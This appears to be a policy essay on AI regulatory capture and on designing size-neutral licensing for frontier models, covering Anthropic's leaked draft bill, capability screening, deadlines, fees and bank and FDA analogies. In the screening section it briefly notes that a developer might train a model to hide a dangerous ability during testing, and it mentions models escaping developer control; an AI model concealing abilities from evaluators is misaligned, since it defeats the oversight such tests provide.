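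Defenders of the companies can also argue that the danger is real. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own. A real danger gives a company a reason to support regulation other than hurting its rivals, but it doesn't prove that a proposed rule is the right one. Amodei called for AI regulation in testimony to Congress in July 2023, when Anthropic was a small challenger to Google. This makes it less likely that he adopted the position to protect a lead, though a young company may expect to have one later.

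Motives can also be mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that favored bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. The R Street Institute notes that such alliances need not be cynical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts that an AI regulator would also face pressure from other incumbents, such as lawyers, schools and health care providers whose work AI might replace.

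Support for slowing down extends beyond chief executives. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world pace AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later but did not want one yet.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that the industry should not police itself. His objection is harder to answer than Sacks's because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

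### The charge that Anthropic's draft weakens oversight

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. AI safety advocates, who had often been the company's allies, objected that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft was also weaker in several respects than what Anthropic had asked for in June.

| Subject | Anthropic's public position in June | The leaked draft |
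|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register and certify their own competence |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The government can block it, in light of an outside assessment | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State AI laws | Congress should leave them alone unless it passes a rigorous federal law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

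Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. Stanciuc reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway when deciding whether the risk was imminent, but listing only the harm of blocking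 the model could still influence the result.

Hashim also points out that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. The draft would also override many state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

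Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's published framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down its models. He defended court review as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. He added that the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

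Mowshowitz objected that a dangerous model has to be taken down before the legal argument takes place, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He added that a company circulating a bill shows what terms it would accept, so Anthropic had apparently been content with weak ones as late as September.

The court requirement may be more a response to the export controls the government placed on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 than an attempt to avoid oversight. Hashim himself describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch." That experience would explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but not why it let evaluators certify themselves.

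### Testing the charges

SB 1047 also belongs in the comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

| What an accuser must show | Safety rules protect the leaders | Anthropic's draft weakens oversight | Companies defeated SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definite public interest | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Policy moved away from it | No | No | Disputed |
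| The industry intended the shift | Indirect evidence only | Anthropic wrote the text, but its motive is disputed | Yes, for the bill's defeat |
| The industry's action caused it | No | No | Plausible but unproven |

The public interest is hard to define for all three charges. Carpenter suggested defining it by the purposes of existing statutes, but Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. The state laws offer a partial substitute, but the leaked draft would override parts of them without giving officials the power to set stronger standards later. Judging Sacks's charge would require deciding how much competition the public should give up for a given gain in safety, and neither side has specified this in a way that evidence could contradict.

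Neither Sacks nor the safety advocates can yet cite a federal law that gave the companies what they wanted, so both charges are about attempted capture or the risk of it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, and no law grants the antitrust relief that a coordinated slowdown might need. The state laws in force are also poor evidence for Sacks's charge, because they put their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

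The best evidence of intent to support Sacks's charge is a line in Amodei's September essay, which says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". A critic can read this as a plan to preserve Anthropic's lead. But a sincere advocate of slowing down would have to offer the same reassurance, because any company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. Early versions of the proposal could help show which reading is right, especially if they showed whether Anthropic ever considered a limit that bound the leaders and left smaller rivals free to catch up.

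Intent is clearer for SB 1047, which the companies openly opposed. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Several members of Congress had also urged him to veto it. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which Anthropic supported. The companies' opposition probably mattered, but the public record does not show whether he would have signed SB 1047 without it.

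Anthropic's draft will be easier to test for capture than most cases because its text is now public. If a federal law lets evaluators certify themselves, researchers can compare the law's wording with the draft, ask which congressional offices received the draft, and find out whether officials had recommended licensing instead. Matching wording would show that the company supplied the text, but to show capture, researchers would still need evidence that Congress would otherwise have chosen a stronger rule.

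## Design choices that keep AI entry criteria neutral across firm sizes

Legislators can make an entry test fairer and harder to capture without judging any AI company's intentions. They can remove the advantages that large, early or well-connected firms have had in finance, aviation and medicine. Most of these changes have drawbacks, and some could let a dangerous model pass if legislators adopted them carelessly.

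### Making duties depend on what a model can do

Under the American thresholds, a small firm with a dangerous model can escape most duties because its revenue or spending is low. Basing the duties on what a model can do would close that gap. A public laboratory would run a short screening test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. A model that showed such an ability would need a full test, whoever built it, and any other model could go on sale.

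A regulator would still use computing power to help decide which models to screen. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of computing power as a filter among the five main challenges to its approval scheme, and calls for research into better filters. Because screening costs little, the regulator could set the computing threshold for it well below the one for other duties. It could also screen smaller models for specific reasons, such as training on virus data or on a frontier model's answers.

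The trigger works only if the measurement behind it is reliable. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules, Khan (2026) notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. A developer might also train a model to hide an ability during screening. Until tests improve, it would be unwise to let a good screening result excuse the largest training runs from a full test.

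### Published criteria and worked guidance

Firms that apply frequently learn what officials want, and published criteria give newcomers some of the same knowledge. Stern found that device approvals became about 40 percent faster after the FDA issued guidance, which suggests that the benefit can be large. The most useful guidance includes a sample application and examples of evidence that passed or failed, with the reasons for each decision.

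It is harder to decide how specific the binding rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI, supervise developers closely, and make the rules more specific over time. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and the paper accepts that more specific rules might be better if they can't. This is much more likely to be true of Firm A, which has lawyers and regular contact with officials, than of Firm C. A regulator could help Firm C by keeping the legal duty broad but publishing worked examples that any developer may follow or replace with an equally safe method.

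Like medical examiners, the regulator could keep the questions secret and publish the abilities it tests, the evidence it accepts and the pass mark.

Private advice from a regulator can restore the advantage that published criteria remove. FDA's plan, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, would let device makers get written answers to narrow follow-up questions within 45 days and ask a supervisor to review inconsistent advice. An AI regulator could also publish the general content of its answers, so that Firm C benefits from Firm A's questions.

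### Deadlines, and what happens when the regulator misses one

A deadline limits how long applicants wait for a decision, and waiting is hardest on a firm with no other product to sell. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which authorises banks and insurers, has six months to decide on a complete application and 12 months on an incomplete one. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it would cut these limits to four and ten months, according to HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Treasury confirms reforms to FSMA statutory deadlines* (2026) notes that the change is in the Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026-27.

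In the Treasury's consultation, 97 percent of those who answered the question supported shorter deadlines. This is unsurprising, since 36 of the 43 responses came from financial firms and their trade bodies. The one objector feared that regulators would put speed ahead of thoroughness. The seriousness of that risk depends largely on what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

| If the regulator misses the deadline | What the applicant can do | Main danger |
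|---|---|---|
| Silence means approval | Release the model | An overloaded regulator lets a dangerous model through |
| Silence means refusal | Apply again or go to court | Officials can block a firm without giving a reason |
| One short extension, with published reasons | Wait for a fixed time, after which a senior official must decide | Officials use the extension routinely |

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if the government's evaluation centre ran out of time. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when the centre was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

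American drug law once had a similar rule. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. The safeguard worked because one official found a way around the deadline. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review an application and barred companies from selling a new drug without its approval.

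An extension is therefore the better choice for a model that has shown a dangerous ability. Silence could reasonably mean approval for a minor update to a model that has already passed.

### Letting new firms start under restrictions

A new firm may need official permission before it can raise the money to satisfy the regulator. New British banks had this problem, because many suppliers would not deal with a company that had no banking licence, according to Bank of England's *Two years on from the March 2013 publication*. After a review in 2013, regulators offered new banks an optional stage called mobilisation. The Bank of England describes the current process:

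1. The applicant meets the same basic legal conditions as any other bank. It needs a finished business plan, its most important managers, and enough capital for the restricted period, which is often less than it will need later.
2. The regulators authorise the bank but limit its total deposits to £50,000.
3. The bank has up to 12 months to finish its computer systems, hire staff and raise more money.
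4. It applies to have the limit lifted at least three months before the period ends. If it cannot finish, the regulators may withdraw its authorisation.

Three of the first five banks authorised after the review used mobilisation, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Lower barriers hasten new mortgage lender launches* (2014). But four of the five were branches or subsidiaries of overseas banks, so at least two of the three that used mobilisation were not independent start-ups.

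Regulators authorised 69 banks between 2013 and November 2026, including 40 new British ones, according to the Bank of England's *New banks authorised since 2013* (2026). Twelve of the 40 no longer have authorisation. Banks also leave through mergers or by choice, so these exits do not prove that regulators admitted them too easily.

Mobilisation has not prevented a fall in applications for British banking licences, which dropped from 11 in 2020 to none in 2025, according to City AM's *‘Make the process look less scary’*. One possible reason is that mobilisation does not shorten the preparation before an application, which the regulators' New Bank Start-up Unit (2019) put at 12 to 24 months.

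Britain also plans provisional licences for other young financial firms. These would generally last up to 18 months, under close supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *UK provisional licences authorisation regime* (2025). Macfarlanes' *The FCA’s provisional licenses authorisation regime* explains that a firm that applied for full authorisation in good time could keep its provisional licence until the regulator decided. A slow decision would therefore not force the firm to close.

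An AI regulator would have to restrict a model's dangerous ability rather than copy the £50,000 limit. That limit works because depositors can lose no more than they have put in, whereas a single user might cause a catastrophe with a dangerous model. Firm C, for example, might sell its model with the biology functions blocked while the full test continued. From the first day, the firm would need strong protection against theft, just as a new bank needs capital. This arrangement would not suit a model that anyone can download, because users could remove the block.

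### What the British sandbox achieved

In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a "sandbox" in which firms test new financial products on a limited number of customers under supervision. Each firm gets a case officer who helps it through the rules. Between 2016 and 2019 the FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants. Age, size and profitability did not affect eligibility, and established firms could apply too.

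*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered a sandbox with firms that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, participants raised 15 percent more capital, or about $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. The effect was stronger for small and young firms. It was weaker where the chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers supplied knowledge that other firms lacked. In a separate comparison, 75 percent of sandbox firms were still operating, against 60 percent of similar firms that had never entered.

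Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, were less convinced that participants gained. They matched each sandbox firm with a similar start-up outside the sandbox. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but no better after the sandbox than before it, so the FCA may have chosen stronger companies. However, the fundraising comparison covered only 38 sandbox firms and could have missed a moderate gain. Cornelli and colleagues also warn that entry to the sandbox was not random.

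Hellmann and colleagues found a benefit for firms outside the sandbox. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more high-growth companies appeared in its industry and start-ups there raised more money. They suggest that competitors can copy methods the regulator has already accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to do the same. An AI regulator could encourage this by publishing what it learned from each supervised trial.

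Neither study measured harm to customers, so the sandbox is better evidence about funding and entry than about safety. The FCA also required each product to improve on what was already available, a mild form of need test. This test does little damage if rejected firms can still apply for an ordinary licence, but it would be a serious barrier if the sandbox were the only practical way into the market.

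### Rivals and firms already in the market

An AI licensing law should not make an applicant prove that the public needs another model. A test like this kept every new trunk airline out of the American market for forty years, and Congress abolished it without relaxing the safety rules.

Competitors should not be able to veto an applicant's entry, although they may know about a real defect. The regulator could accept written evidence about safety until a fixed date, publish it, and disregard any business that competitors expect to lose. An objection would not pause the time limit for the review. The regulator could still reopen the case if new evidence of danger emerged after the date.

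Existing models should face the same test as new ones, or the law will protect whichever firms happened to be early. The difficulty is evaluators' limited capacity, as Europe found with medical devices. If ten existing models and two new ones need a full test, and evaluators can complete four a year, the last model waits three years. The regulator could test the most dangerous models first and draw lots among those of equal risk, so that neither firm size nor application date determines the order.

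While the queue lasts, existing models could stay on sale only if newcomers could sell similar ones under the same conditions. This would treat firms equally but leave more untested models in use. For models that failed the screening, it would be safer to block the dangerous functions until the full test, whether or not the model was already on sale.

### Who writes the tests and who runs them

A neutral law can still favour incumbents if they write the test. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government's evaluation centre would publish its evaluation methods. It would develop them with the leading developers, partly from measurements those companies supply. Khan argues that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks is in effect an industry regime.

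A law could limit people from regulated firms to a minority of any standard-setting panel, count recent employees and shareholders as industry members, and reserve some of the industry seats for small developers. It could also leave the final decision to public officials and require them to publish the methods and have outsiders check them. A minority limit would not be enough on its own, because the other members may defer to the industry experts, as Justice Alito noted about boards with a few dentists. The panel could also lose some expertise, but officials can recover much of it by taking evidence from companies in public without giving them a vote.

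Government laboratories would spare small developers the fixed cost of testing. Khan notes that private assessors are most useful when there is too much work for the government. There are only about five frontier developers, so a government laboratory could be quicker to set up than a system of private assessors and more independent of the companies it tests.

That argument weakens as the number of models grows. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Fully testing them at $5 million each would cost $150 million, while the House draft that Khan discusses implied about $100 million a year for the government's centre. Screening would reduce the cost, but Khan expects hiring specialists to be the harder problem because AI companies can pay them more.

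A single public test can also miss a risk, so every developer may pass without addressing it. Independent evaluators should therefore be able to test the same models and publish their conclusions, even when these differ from the public test's results.

### Fees that small firms can pay

The FDA charges small device makers about a quarter of the standard fee for most applications. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists these rates for the year ending September 2027.

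| Application | Standard fee | Small business fee |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a high-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| New type of low- or moderate-risk device | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Device similar to one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 |

A medical device company qualifies for reduced FDA application fees if it and its affiliates have gross receipts below $100 million, and it may pay nothing for its first application for a high-risk device if they are below $30 million, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026). Counting affiliates stops a large company from getting the lower fees through a small subsidiary. But the FDA waives the $13,785 annual registration fee only for companies that have receipts of $1 million or less and prove hardship.

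In the 2025 fiscal year, 51 percent of companies that submitted a device similar to an existing one qualified as small, as did 81 percent of those with a new type of low- or moderate-risk device. Small firms do apply, but these figures do not show how many would have stayed away at the full price. The discount on a high-risk device is $477,549, less than 1 percent of the $75 million that surveyed companies said it costs to meet the FDA's requirements for one. Lower fees help much more if the regulator also reduces the cost of gathering evidence.

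Receipts would be the wrong measure of an AI developer's ability to pay. Under the FDA's rule, an investor-funded laboratory that had spent $5 billion and earned $2 million would get its first application free. An AI regulator could base the fee on AI spending instead. It could also use a sliding scale to avoid the sudden jump in the FDA's device fees, where a company with $99 million in receipts pays a quarter of the fee for a high-risk device and one with $101 million pays all of it.

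From 2028, the FDA plans to tie fee reductions to American tax returns. This would support domestic industry, but it would not be neutral, because two equally small firms could pay different amounts depending on where they are based.

Scaled fees need not weaken the safety test if the regulator's budget does not fall with them. But if Firm A's fees supplied most of that budget, officials would have a reason to keep Firm A happy. Congress could avoid this by setting the regulator's budget separately from its fee income.

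### Reasons, appeals and scheduled review

Officials who must explain each decision in writing have less room to favour a firm they know. A small applicant can also learn from the written reasons what to fix. Officials should give reasons for approvals as well as refusals, since a favour is usually an approval.

A right of appeal can favour rich firms if the only route is a long court case. A cheaper first stage would be a review within 30 days by someone outside the team that refused the model, with the courts available afterwards. The model would stay off the market during the appeal, so appealing would add little risk. Over time, though, officials might start approving doubtful models from companies with many lawyers to avoid appeals.

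Scheduled reviews keep old thresholds from staying in force by default. California's Department of Technology must assess by January 2027, and every year after, whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit the technology, according to BCLP's *From veto to victory*. The British Treasury wants the power to change its licensing deadlines by secondary legislation, which would be faster than passing a new act but would give ministers more discretion.

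An AI regulator's review should consider both raising and lowering each threshold, unlike the FRONTIER Act, which allows thresholds to be raised but not lowered. Setting a fixed date for the review means it does not depend on a company asking for it. It also gives companies a regular occasion to lobby, so the regulator should publish what they submit.

### Exempting small firms or helping them pass

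An exemption saves small firms money and time and needs no public budget, but it leaves their dangerous models untested. Helping small firms meet the same standard would close that gap, though taxpayers or larger developers would have to pay for the help.

Even with help, some small firms will fail a size-neutral test. If Firm C cannot afford to protect a dangerous model from theft, it should fail, because a thief could do as much harm with its model as with Firm A's.

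The three invented developers show how the options compare, on these assumptions:

- Each firm has one finished model. The models from Firms A and C can help someone design a pathogen, and Firm B's cannot.
- A full test costs $5 million, takes six months and always finds the danger. The developer then fixes the problem at no extra cost.
- Under the uniform licence, every firm takes the full test and pays for it.
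- Under the size exemption, firms with less than $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months skip the test, and the others pay for it.
- Under the capability test, a public laboratory first screens every model. This takes a month, costs the public $200,000 a model and misses nothing. Only dangerous models take the full test. Their developers pay 0.1 percent of their 36-month AI spending, up to $5 million, and the public pays the rest.
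- While a model waits, the firm keeps spending on the part of its business that depends on it: a tenth for Firm A, half for Firm B and all of it for Firm C.

| | Uniform licence | Size exemption | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A: charge and delay | $5m, 6 months | $5m, 6 months | $5m, 7 months |
| Firm A: total cost, as a share of AI spending | $505m, 1.7% | $505m, 1.7% | $588m, 2.0% |
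| Firm B: charge and delay | $5m, 6 months | $5m, 6 months | No charge, 1 month |
| Firm B: total cost, as a share of AI spending | $172m, 8.6% | $172m, 8.6% | $28m, 1.4% |
| Firm C: charge and delay | $5m, 6 months | None | $0.3m, 7 months |
| Firm C: total cost, as a share of AI spending | $55m, 18.3% | None | $59m, 19.5% |
| Cost to the public | None | None | $5.3m |
| Dangerous models released untested | None | Firm C's | None |

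The capability test helps Firm B most, because its harmless model goes on sale after a month. Firm C does slightly worse than under the uniform licence, because the extra month of screening costs it $8.3 million and the subsidy saves it $4.7 million.

A shorter wait would help Firm C more than a larger subsidy. If the laboratory screened the model during the last month of training, Firm C's total cost would fall to about $50 million. If published guidance also shortened the full test by 40 percent, as it did for the device makers in Stern's study, the cost would be about $30 million, or 10 percent of its AI spending. Guidance would also shorten the wait under a uniform licence, so it is worth publishing under either design.

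Assuming that screening misses nothing makes the capability test look better than it is. Suppose 25 developers each release one model a year. The five with the largest training runs each have a 50 percent chance of producing a dangerous model, the other 20 each have a 1 percent chance, and screening misses one dangerous model in ten.

| Rule | Dangerous models that escape the full test |
|---|---|
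| Test the five largest training runs and exempt the rest | One every 5 years |
| Screen all 25 and fully test those that show danger | One about every 4 years |
| Fully test the five largest and screen the rest | One every 50 years |

On these figures, screening alone is slightly worse than exempting the smaller developers, because it sometimes misses a dangerous model from one of the largest training runs. The combined rule is far safer than either. If the smaller developers' chance of producing a dangerous model were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, exempting them would let through one dangerous model a year, and screening everyone would let through about one every three years. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the combined rule does best in both cases. It also bases the automatic full test on the size of the training run, not the company.

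### Figures that would reveal bias

Even a well-designed test can favour some firms in practice, and outsiders need data to notice. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) already publishes some of this data. According to its *PRA secondary competitiveness and growth objectives report 2025/26* (2026), it closed nine applications from new firms in the year to February 2026, with a median time of 276 days, down from 348 the year before. The report gives separate figures for banks and insurers, and for British and overseas firms, but not for firms of different sizes or ages.

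Refusal rates alone would miss most unsuccessful applicants. The PRA refused none of the 22 new-firm applications it closed over two years, but applicants withdrew four of them. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27* (2026), it also counts a withdrawn application and a later resubmission as separate cases. A firm that withdrew after six months, then reapplied and waited another six, would therefore appear as two fairly quick cases.

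An AI regulator could publish the following figures by firm size, firm age and the risk of the model.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Months from first contact to final decision, including resubmissions | Slower treatment of newcomers | Some firms make contact before they are ready |
| Refusals, withdrawals and applications abandoned before filing | Firms that officials discourage without refusing | Firms also give up for commercial reasons |
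| Applicant's total cost, as a share of AI spending | Fixed costs that burden small firms | Firms may exaggerate what they spent |
| Requests for more information, per application | Stricter demands on unfamiliar firms | Some applications really are incomplete |
| Meetings with officials before filing | Unequal access | Newcomers may need more help |
| Serious problems found after approval | A lower standard for favoured firms | Such problems are rare, and popular models get more scrutiny |

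Adjusting for risk can eliminate an apparent gap in review times between small and large firms. Suppose small firms submit eight high-risk models and two low-risk ones, while large firms submit two high-risk models and eight low-risk ones. If every high-risk review takes eight months and every low-risk review takes two, small firms wait 6.8 months on average and large firms 3.2, even though models of equal risk take equally long to review. The adjustment can also hide bias if officials tend to call small firms' models high-risk, so the risk category should come from the screening result and not from the official reviewing the application.

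With perhaps a dozen applications a year, averages will not be very reliable. The regulator could combine several years of data and publish each case without confidential details. It could also remove the developer's name from a random sample of applications and give them to a second team. If the second team were consistently more favourable to small firms than the first, that would be strong evidence of bias, although an experienced reviewer might still recognise a developer's model.
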